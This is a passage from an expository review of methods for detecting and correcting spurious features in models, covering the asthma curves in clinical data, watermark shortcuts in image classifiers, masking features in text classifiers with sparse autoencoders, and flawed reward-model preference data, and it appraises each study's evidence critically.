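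### Clinical work in 2025 and 2026

Lengerich and colleagues automated part of the search for suspicious curves. Their statistical tests include one for sudden jumps and one for changes in a curve's direction. They applied the method to three intensive care datasets from one hospital system, together spanning three decades. In all three, patients with a blood sodium level above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, although the higher level is more dangerous without treatment. In the newest dataset, which recorded treatments, doctors gave more water and electrolytes around the level where the risk began to fall.

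This is better evidence for the treatment explanation than the pneumonia records could provide, because it includes the treatment itself. Lengerich and colleagues also conclude from such curves that if treatment makes the sickest patients safer than those with milder problems, doctors might save lives by treating the milder cases earlier. A strange curve may therefore be a reason to change the care as well as the model.

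Automatic tests can show a reader where to look, and language models can now help interpret the curves, but neither would have flagged the asthma term by its shape. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its graph has only two values and no jump or bend to detect. To catch the error, someone has to know that asthma doesn't make pneumonia less dangerous.

Other recent projects involve clinicians while the model is still being developed. The *HACHI* framework builds readable models from clinical notes and repeatedly revises them using clinicians' feedback. According to *Human-AI Co-Design Refines Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), this feedback exposed data problems and improved results in two clinical tasks, but the models still need prospective testing before hospitals use them. Wang and colleagues had also planned to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance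 over time.

Most clinical research uses explanations less ambitiously. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. These studies usually ranked features by importance after training, and few connected the results to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. Such a ranking might have listed asthma as important without showing that the model had its effect backwards.

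## Image classifiers that rely on watermarks and backgrounds

The asthma rule was easy to question because it was about something everyone understands. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a reader would learn nothing from a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6". Researchers therefore often start from heat maps, which are local explanations that highlight the parts of a single image that raised the score for a class.

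*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heat maps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics of small image patches. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, often in that corner.

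When the researchers erased the tag from one of these photographs, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier changed its answer to "horse". As with the asthma rule, the test score did not reveal the fault, because the test photographs also had the tag. A search for wrong predictions could easily miss it too, since the classifier was right about the tagged horses and would make mistakes only when the tag appeared on something else or a horse appeared without it.

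### From single heat maps to a summary

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and the heat map of an untagged photograph doesn't reveal the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps of a whole class so that a person needs to inspect only a few clusters.

The heat maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's output score, divides it among the neurons in the layer below, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Neuron i receives

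Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, and zᵢⱼ is how much neuron i contributed to neuron j. If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the output score.

SpRAy then turns the heat maps into a summary:

1. The software shrinks every map to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 squares, and say that sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
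2. It links each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. It looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
4. A person inspects the groups and decides which of them reflect a valid way to recognise the object.

The third step uses a standard result about networks of links. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a matrix with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that is completely separate from the others. For four maps that form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, they become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump after the second value still indicates two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which people read in the same way.)

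SpRAy grouped the older classifier's horse predictions into four clusters. In one, the classifier focused on horses and riders, and in another, on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the last two it focused on the tag, with portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one dense group, and so did clustering the neural network's heat maps. The tag clusters therefore reflected how the older classifier made its decisions, not an obvious similarity between the pictures.

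The researchers had already found the tag by reading heat maps, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known fault. Their result on aeroplanes is better evidence that it can find unknown ones. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers' software had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. On aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the SpRAy clusters revealed that the network was using it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they read heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. However, the people who noticed the fault had built the method, and only blinded user studies can show whether others would spot such a fault in heat maps.

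Some clusters are harder to judge than one based on a copyright tag. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is real evidence for a boat, so relying on it is a fault only if the classifier will have to recognise boats on land.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the maps as points on a plane, so that a person can look for clusters by eye. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and traces a shortcut to skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes the skull from the scan.

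### What a model should know and what it uses

A heat map cannot highlight an object that the classifier ignored. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Scalpel-HS, a system in which crowd workers describe both what a classifier uses and what it should use.

In their main example, a classifier labels a photograph of a kitchen "conference room". Workers who see the heat map report that the classifier relied on a chair and the ceiling. Other workers see the photograph without the heat map, and they list the objects that identify it as a kitchen: a microwave, an oven, a counter and a sink. The software compares the two lists and records mismatches such as

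⟨kitchen, −oven, conference room⟩.

This means the classifier mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it missed the oven. A plus sign marks an object the classifier should not have relied on. For example, ⟨conference room, +sofa, living room⟩ means that a sofa led the classifier to mistake a conference room for a living room.

To limit the work, the software groups images that are similar in appearance and content, and workers annotate one representative image from each group. The workers who describe the heat map draw boxes around the highlighted objects, name them, and rate how relevant each is to the scene. The other workers start from a list of objects and relations that software has detected, such as "oven in room". They correct this list, rate each item from 1 to 20, add anything missing, and choose the smallest set of items that identifies the scene. Once the workers' answers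 explain an error that the classifier made with high confidence on the representative image, the software flags other images in the same group on which the classifier is also highly confident.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested Scalpel-HS on nine kinds of indoor scene from two collections, PLACES and MIT67. They planted faults by changing the training data. For instance, they removed pictures containing a bed from every class except "bedroom", so that the classifier would learn to treat any bed as proof of a bedroom. They also removed pictures containing an oven from the kitchen class, so that the classifier would not learn to use ovens as evidence of a kitchen. Workers annotated 300 images from each collection. The researchers recruited a different 300 workers for each of the two tasks.

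One of the two classifiers tested made 1,543 errors on PLACES that matched a planted fault. Based on the published recall figures, Scalpel-HS found and correctly explained about 930 of them. On MIT67, it did so for about 675 of 1,596. Each annotated image therefore led to two or three explained errors. The results varied greatly by fault. On PLACES, 94% of its flags for the bed fault were correct, but only 9% were correct for the fault in which the classifier missed a woman at a table in a conference room.

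The system by Sharifi Noorian and colleagues detected unknown unknowns with an F1 score on average 31% higher than that of the bandit method by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The largest lead was 0.79 to 0.48. On PLACES, however, the two methods were almost level for errors caused by a missed object, at 0.60 to 0.59 for one classifier and 0.62 to 0.60 for the other. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues write that their system was best on every measure, but in their table the bandit method had higher recall in one setting, 0.63 to 0.53. The comparison also counts images rather than annotation time, and the bandit method needs only a label for each image, which takes far less time than drawing boxes and rating objects.

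With 300 annotated images, the workers' two tasks together improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version of the system without workers. Adding the list of what the classifier should know to the description of what it used improved precision and recall by 5% each, so most of the gain in precision came from the workers who described heat maps.

Neither task asked workers to look for a fault, so their success didn't depend on a hint. They didn't have to notice a mistake either, because each worker described a single image and the software assembled the descriptions into a list of mismatches. Scalpel-HS is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary people can supply the parts of a useful summary than that they could find faults by reading one. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues measured only detection and did not retrain the classifiers.

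### Correcting the classifier

A problematic tag can be cropped out of the training photographs, but a colour tint that covers the whole image has no such simple remedy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes and tests several methods that work on the classifier itself.

One of them, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), starts with the clusters that SpRAy produces. A person inspects them and labels each image according to whether the spurious feature is present. The software then takes the activations in one layer of the network, which are the list of numbers that the layer produces for an image. It subtracts the average activations of images without the feature from the average for images with it to get a vector, v. All these images should come from the same class, because if most of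 the images with a watermark show smiling people and most of the others don't, v would also describe smiling.

The software then continues training the network with an added penalty. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

prediction loss + λ · (∇f(a) · v)².

The activations are a, and f(a) is the class score. The term in brackets measures how much the score changes when the activations move in the watermark direction v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) with a watermark and (1, 1) without. Then v is the difference, (2, 0). If the score is 0.5a₁ + 0.8a₂, moving along v changes it by 1, and the penalty is λ. If further training reduces the first weight to 0.1, the change falls to 0.2 and the penalty to 0.04λ. The second weight can stay the same because it has nothing to do with the watermark.

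In a real network, the direction of the watermark may overlap with that of a valid feature, in which case the penalty suppresses both.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works without labels for the spurious feature. For each image, a generator makes a slightly altered copy that the classifier assigns to the other class. A teacher then decides whether the true class has changed. For example, a classifier may have learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling. Given an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the generator may change only the watermark, making it bolder, and the classifier changes its answer to "smiling". The teacher marks the person as still not smiling, and the software adds the new picture to the training data with the label "not smiling".

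This is a counterexample to the watermark rule. In explanatory guided learning, a supervisor would supply one like it after reading the rule. In CFKD, the software makes the counterexample and the teacher only checks it, so the teacher doesn't have to suspect the watermark beforehand.

### How well finding and fixing work with little data

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on nine versions of five datasets, with one known spurious feature in each version. They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data is often scarce, so eight of the versions had only 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. Some combinations of class and spurious feature were rare. In one version with faces, only 8 training images showed an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, and only 8 showed a smiling person with a faint one.

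The uncorrected classifier for this version was right on 94% of the validation images, which had the same bias as the training data. The test images fall into four groups by true class and watermark. The classifier's average group accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the four groups, was only 51.3%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 7.3%.

SpRAy had trouble finding the rare groups. It worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where the spurious feature was background brightness. But on the faces with watermarks, it identified 30 images as unsmiling people with a bold watermark, and only 6 were. Delzer and Bender got no usable groups when the spurious feature was gender in a classifier for blond hair. Overall, they obtained labels good enough for correction in five of the nine versions.

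The copyright tag in SpRAy's original success was easier to cluster than these watermarks. The tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs, which is enough to form clear clusters. In the 2026 experiments, every face had a watermark, and only its opacity varied.

Delzer and Bender also had to do a lot of work by hand. They tried different layers and settings, plotted the results, and usually drew the cluster boundaries themselves because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the spurious feature could have reproduced their results. This is a serious objection to using SpRAy to find unanticipated mistakes in small datasets.

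Some of SpRAy's apparent failures could have been discoveries, however. On tissue images from two hospitals, the researchers were looking for a difference in colour, but SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. On the blond-hair data, it often grouped the faces by background colour. The classifiers may have used these features, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this. Their score for SpRAy measures only how well it recovers the planted feature, so finding a different one doesn't raise the score.

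The table shows average group accuracy, in per cent, for the five versions with usable SpRAy labels. "Both classes" means the spurious feature predicted each class in 98% of cases, and "one class" means it did so for only one.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC with true labels | RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
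| Squares, one class | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Faces with watermarks, both classes | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue from two hospitals, one class | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

RR-ClArC usually helped when it used true labels. With SpRAy labels, it lost most of its benefit on the faces and made the follicle classifier worse than before. Its better result with SpRAy labels on the first set of squares is probably due to chance in how the researchers chose the settings, because the validation data contained only two images from each rare group. A model that gets such images right 30% of the time has a 9% chance of getting both right. Among 50 unrelated, equally poor settings, four or five will on average look perfect on that group.

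CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions, including the two where gender was the spurious feature, and the other methods achieved little in those two. But CFKD still needs independent testing, because Bender created it with other researchers and Delzer had also worked on it. Human experts would have been too slow for a large experiment, so the teacher was another classifier, trained on data without the bias. The comparison therefore assumes that the teacher is reliable on the rare cases.

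A human teacher could find it hard to judge the altered images. CFKD did not improve results on the tissue images in the table, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the altered images to find out why, but could not tell what was wrong with them because judging such images takes an expert in tissue samples.

The two methods that used no explanations generally improved the classifiers less. One of them, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, scored highest (81.8%) on the tissue images where CFKD failed. But it too can be used only after somebody has found the spurious feature and identified which images contain it.

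### Searching ImageNet with and without human review

The best-known version of ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) looked for spurious features in ImageNet on a large scale. Both used explanation methods to bring out features and relied on people to judge them. The time this takes grows with the number of classes. If reviewers judged five features per class at a minute each, one pass through 1,000 classes would take about 83 hours, and having three people check every feature would take 250 hours.

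Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the search in vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the computation in every layer using a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. The transcoder's weights also show how strongly a feature in one layer feeds into a feature in a later one. They call this network of links a global concept circuit. It describes the model as a whole, though they still use a set of images to find which features are active together.

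To search for a spurious feature, the software first finds the feature with the most influence on a class. It then looks for other features that are strongly linked to this one but rarely active with it in pictures of the class. The idea is that a model should not rely heavily on something that seldom accompanies the object. The search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both features through human review.

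The method needs pictures that don't share the training data's bias, so Chen and colleagues combined images from three collections. This may not be enough when an object almost always appears with the same background. Most photographs of boats include water, so the method would probably classify water as a valid feature, even in a model that can't recognise a boat on land.

These two examples are the only published evidence for automatic discovery. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the features their method flags are really spurious, or how many spurious features it misses. They did test whether the links matter to the model by setting the ten most strongly linked features to their average values for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in one model, from 70% to 44% in another, and from 76% to 62% in a third. Doing the same to random features had little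 effect. The circuits therefore contain features that the models use, which is necessary for finding the spurious ones among them.

Another experiment tested whether a model's reliance on backgrounds could be removed. It used pictures of birds in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Chen and colleagues compared the features the model used with each background and switched off those it used with only one. Without retraining, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. The best rival method reached 60% on waterbirds over land. The researchers had told the software which background each picture had, so the experiment shows that they could remove a known fault, but it did not test whether the automatic search would have found it.

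The automatic search returns numbered features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to look at the images that activate a feature most strongly to find out that it represents graffiti.

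## Text classifiers whose learned features people switch off

This kind of labelling is easier with text, because software can print the words that activate a feature. FIND and SHIFT both use this to show people the features a classifier has learned, and people decide which ones are irrelevant to the task and should be switched off.

### Word clouds and a mask

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, divide a text classifier into two parts. The first turns a text into a list of numbers, its features f. The second multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax:

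p = softmax(Wf + b).

W holds the weights, and b is a constant for each class. The classifiers in the main experiments had only 30 features, each responding to phrases of two, three or four words. For each feature, the software collects the phrases in the training texts that activate it and draws them as a word cloud, with the strongest phrases in the largest type.

Ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each word cloud, choosing the class it fits or answering that it could be either. They don't see the classifier's weights, so they don't know which class the feature supports. The software switches the feature off if the majority gave any answer other than that class, so, as with Scalpel-HS, nobody has to notice a mistake.

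Switching a feature off works like deleting a curve from an additive model. The software multiplies each weight by the matching entry of a mask Q:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

The matrix Q starts as all ones, and disabling a feature sets its column to zeros. The software then retrains the last layer on the original training data and leaves everything else fixed.

Suppose a classifier separates atheist from Christian posts, and one feature responds to the names of people who often write about atheism. Its weights are 0.9 for atheism and −0.9 for Christianity. A Christian post that mentions one of these people gives the feature a value of 2 and activates no other feature. If b is zero, the totals are 1.8 for atheism and −1.8 for Christianity, and the classifier predicts atheism with 97% confidence. With the feature switched off, both totals are 0 and the confidence drops to 50%. The classifier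 still can't classify the post, but the low confidence now signals this, which makes the mistake a known unknown.

This only works if people can judge a feature from its word cloud. To test that, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by the workers' answers. Macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 0.732 with all features, 0.676 without the ten best-rated, 0.710 without the middle ten, and 0.743 without the ten worst-rated. The workers' ranking therefore roughly matched the features' real value. On a task with four product categories, however, removing the ten worst-rated features lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those features were of some use.

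The ranking failed for a recurrent network, a design that reads a text word by word. On the restaurant reviews, removing its ten best-rated features hardly changed the score, while removing the middle ten did more harm. The researchers suspect that their word clouds did not show what these features responded to.

### Workers with and without a hint

In the second experiment, the classifiers had to label biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and they often got female surgeons and male nurses wrong. The workers knew which bias to look for, because the instructions told them firmly not to treat gender terms as evidence for either job. The researchers measured the bias as

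FPED = |FPR − FPR(male)| + |FPR − FPR(female)|,

where FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels as nurses. A value of 0 means the rate is the same for men and women. The workers' answers switched off about 11 of the 30 features, and FPED fell from 0.250 to 0.163. The matching measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. Macro F1 dropped only from 0.950 to 0.934.

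Some of the remaining features mixed gender with occupation. One responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", which most workers reasonably assigned to surgeons. The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature whose main phrases included gender terms, even if those phrases also concerned the job. This lowered the two measures to 0.118 and 0.085 with almost no further loss in macro F1.

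The same instructions increased bias in a classifier for abusive language, which tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. After the workers' changes, FPED rose from 0.232 to 0.303. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women, such as "these girls are terrible". Retraining may have given these features more weight after others were switched off, though the researchers did not test this. The annotator with the stricter rule had to switch off 18 of the 30 features to reduce FPED to 0.205, and macro F1 fell by 4 points.

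In the third experiment, nobody told the workers about any bias, and they only chose a class for each word cloud. For classifiers trained on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, their answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from another source. Many of the prominent words for atheism were names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which are useless outside that newsgroup.

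This is good evidence that ordinary people can help remove a fault they have not heard about. But the researchers chose the newsgroup data because they knew it contained such accidental clues, and it is easy to see that "Keith" doesn't mean atheism. The gain was much smaller when the data had no obvious clues. For classifiers trained on clothing reviews, the researchers switched off six features based on the workers' answers, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old son loves this", and macro F1 on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

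Judging 30 features takes 300 answers. The standard version of BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 features in its last layer, so judging them all would take 7,680 answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also warn that switching off a feature that responds to several unrelated patterns can remove useful patterns along with harmful ones. They suggest combining FIND with methods that separate such patterns.

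### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is one such method. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) show why one is needed for a language model. One neuron they examined in Pythia-70M, a small language model, was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on anything with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell what the neuron contributed to a decision, so they had no basis for keeping it or switching it off.

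The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the language model's activations as a sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is the list of numbers that one part of the model produces for a word. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The constant b is the same for every word, and ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to capture. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x, but only a small fraction of them are active at once. Training minimises

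‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|,

where x̂ is the sum without ε. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises total activity. Suppose the autoencoder can reproduce a pattern either with one feature at strength 5, or with two features at right angles to each other at strengths 3 and 4. Both versions are exact, since 3² + 4² = 5², but the penalties are 5λ and 7λ. Training therefore favours a dedicated feature for any pattern that occurs often.

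This formula has no term for meaning, so people have to check whether the features are readable. Marks and colleagues asked members of an online group of machine learning researchers to rate readability from 0 to 100. Among the units that mattered most to a profession classifier, sparse features averaged 81.5 and neurons averaged 36.0. The sum left out 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can read that part.

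### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SHIFT uses these features to correct a classifier. Marks and colleagues tested it on biographies from the same collection as FIND's surgeon and nurse biographies, but they included only male professors and female nurses in the training data, so gender predicted the label perfectly. More data of the same kind could not have shown whether the classifier was using profession or gender.

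The software ranks features by how much they affect the classifier's answers. It estimates

effect = m(x with feature i set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Rerunning the classifier for every feature would take too long, so the software uses gradients, which measure how fast m changes as a feature changes. If a feature has strength 3 and m falls by 0.2 for each unit of strength, setting it to zero raises m by about 0.6. That would reduce a confidence of 90% to about 49%. (Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two strengths, because the slope can change along the way.)

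The ranking produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most in a large general collection, and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed the feature. One feature responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers switched it off. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN", the abbreviation for registered nurse. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the job.

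They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. For male professors and female nurses, an answer that fits the profession also fits the gender, but for the other two groups, any answer fits exactly one of them. If a is the accuracy on the first pair of groups and b the accuracy on the second, the accuracy is (a + b)/2 for profession and (a + 1 − b)/2 for gender. The original classifier's published accuracies were 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender, which gives estimates of a = 99.3% and b = 24.5%.

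| Classifier | All four groups | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Worst single group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Last layer also retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to tell women from men. Switching off the features removed most of this, and after retraining the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on all four groups. The retraining used the same biased biographies, but little information about gender was left for the classifier to use, and its answers matched gender only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. By contrast, when researchers retrain a pneumonia model without the asthma feature, other features can absorb its effect.

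Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT does not require knowing the unintended signal in advance. That is true of the procedure, which used no gender labels to select features. But the researchers who judged the features had also built the biased dataset, so they knew what to look for. Someone unaware of the bias might well have suspected gender, because many of the 67 features detected pronouns or names, but nobody tested this.

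The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* makes this objection and tries a much simpler remedy, deleting gender-related words before training. On a different language model, a classifier trained on the biased biographies without those words was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on the unbiased data itself. If deleting words works this well, SHIFT's accuracy is weak evidence that sparse features can isolate subtler ideas than "she" and "he". But deleting words requires knowing about the bias, whereas a list of features could reveal it. An experiment to show that advantage would need judges who don't know what the fault is.

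### Later tests of sparse features

Much of the later research has removed the human judge altogether. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT. A small classifier trained to recognise the spurious signal, such as gender, picks the features to switch off. The score is

S = (A(after) − A(before)) / (A(ideal) − A(before)),

where each A is an accuracy on the intended task and the ideal classifier has learned from unbiased data. By this formula, the 55 features that Marks and colleagues switched off would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The automated test starts with labels for the bias, so it measures only how cleanly an autoencoder separates gender from profession. It can't show whether anyone would have discovered the problem.

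The test is unreliable even as a measure of separation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. When the test removed 500 features, the average score was 0.351, and the results varied so much that two single runs would have to differ by 0.086 to show a real difference. The score at this setting also fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which wrongly suggests that training makes them worse. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders scored worse when the test removed many features. Chanin concludes that nobody should use this test to evaluate sparse autoencoders. These results don't contradict the original SHIFT experiment, but they mean that researchers have no dependable way to tell whether newer autoencoders would make SHIFT work better.

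The comparison with simpler methods is also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods without autoencoders gave similar results to sparse features in identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, a use for which sparse features had at first looked promising.

Shan and Mueller got better results in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, where they switched off selected sparse features in Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. When they selected features by their effect on the model's answers, switching them off reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession, which the researchers had chosen as targets beforehand. The model could still recognise which groups names belong to, so a model can keep information about a group while relying on it less.

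*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests sparse features as a warning signal. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Its judgement can change when somebody rewords the text. On one dataset, a detector that used sparse features from a reward model recognised paraphrased cases with 94.6% accuracy. With the model's raw activations, accuracy was 50.9%, about as good as guessing. The advantage was much smaller for another kind of change, where inserted text affected the judgement. On a second dataset, accuracy was 98.1% with raw activations and 100% with sparse features. The detector learned from labelled examples of known problems and no person read the features, so this too is evidence about detecting known problems rather than discovering new ones.

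### Readable summaries of preference data

Faults in reward models often start in the data, which consists of pairs of answers and a record of which one somebody preferred. A summary of those preferences can reveal bad labels before any model learns from them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used language models to compress such data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose, in three steps:

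1. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. An autoencoder then rewrites these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second language model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The software keeps only descriptions that match the feature's activity better than chance.
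3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that people prefer an answer, after adjusting for length.

The third step uses the model

P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ).

Here zⱼ is the activity of feature j, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the total into a probability. A positive βⱼ means people tended to prefer answers with the feature.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the pairs that activated this feature strongly and found that one answer had correctly refused a harmful request, but people had usually chosen the other, which often contained unsafe content.

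The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the highest values for this feature, and trained a reward model on the edited data. This model scored 46.2% on the safety questions of a standard test, up from 8.9% for the original model. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the rest of the test did not change significantly.

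Nobody had told the software to look for refusals, and the earlier method of writing principles had missed this preference. The researchers did have a hint, because others had already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe. The summary added the likely reason and a list of the labels responsible. Three outside machine learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted people's choices. They rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful, but the review did not require them to find or correct a fault.

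An accurate description can still suggest the wrong fault. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Changing these labels would have taught the model to bring up sustainability where nobody wanted it, so it would have been better to add questions for which the subject matters.

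Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. We can't tell from the data alone whether a particular model has done so.

### Testing a plausible cue with edited texts

The same uncertainty affects features inside a model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron active for these people could stand for "doctor" or "male", and no example in the data can show which. The male professors and female nurses in the SHIFT experiment posed a similar problem. The researchers could resolve it partly because they read each feature's activity on general text, where men and women have many kinds of job. In general, someone has to change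 one property while keeping the other fixed to tell which label is right.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test and applies it mainly to classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It starts from superficial cues that a language model proposes after reading unlabelled training examples, rather than from features inside the classifier. The model writes each cue as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". Each cue therefore has an unambiguous meaning, and software can check it on any text.

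A statistical screen then selects cues that predict a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, 59% of the pairs with it would be. A cue has to pass in one part of the data and again in another, which removes many coincidences.

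Next, the software checks how the classifier behaves when a cue is misleading, for example when "never" appears but the sentences don't contradict each other. If the classifier still answers "contradiction" unusually often, the cue goes on to a causal test. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites the text to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the correct answer is still the same. The software then calculates

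Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

"The museum never opens" contradicts "The museum opens every day". Changing the first sentence to "The museum is permanently closed" removes "never" but keeps the contradiction. If the classifier's confidence in "contradiction" falls from 95% to 75%, Δp is −0.20, and the classifier was relying partly on "never". UNMASK confirms a cue if the average Δp over many texts is below −0.03 and statistically significant.

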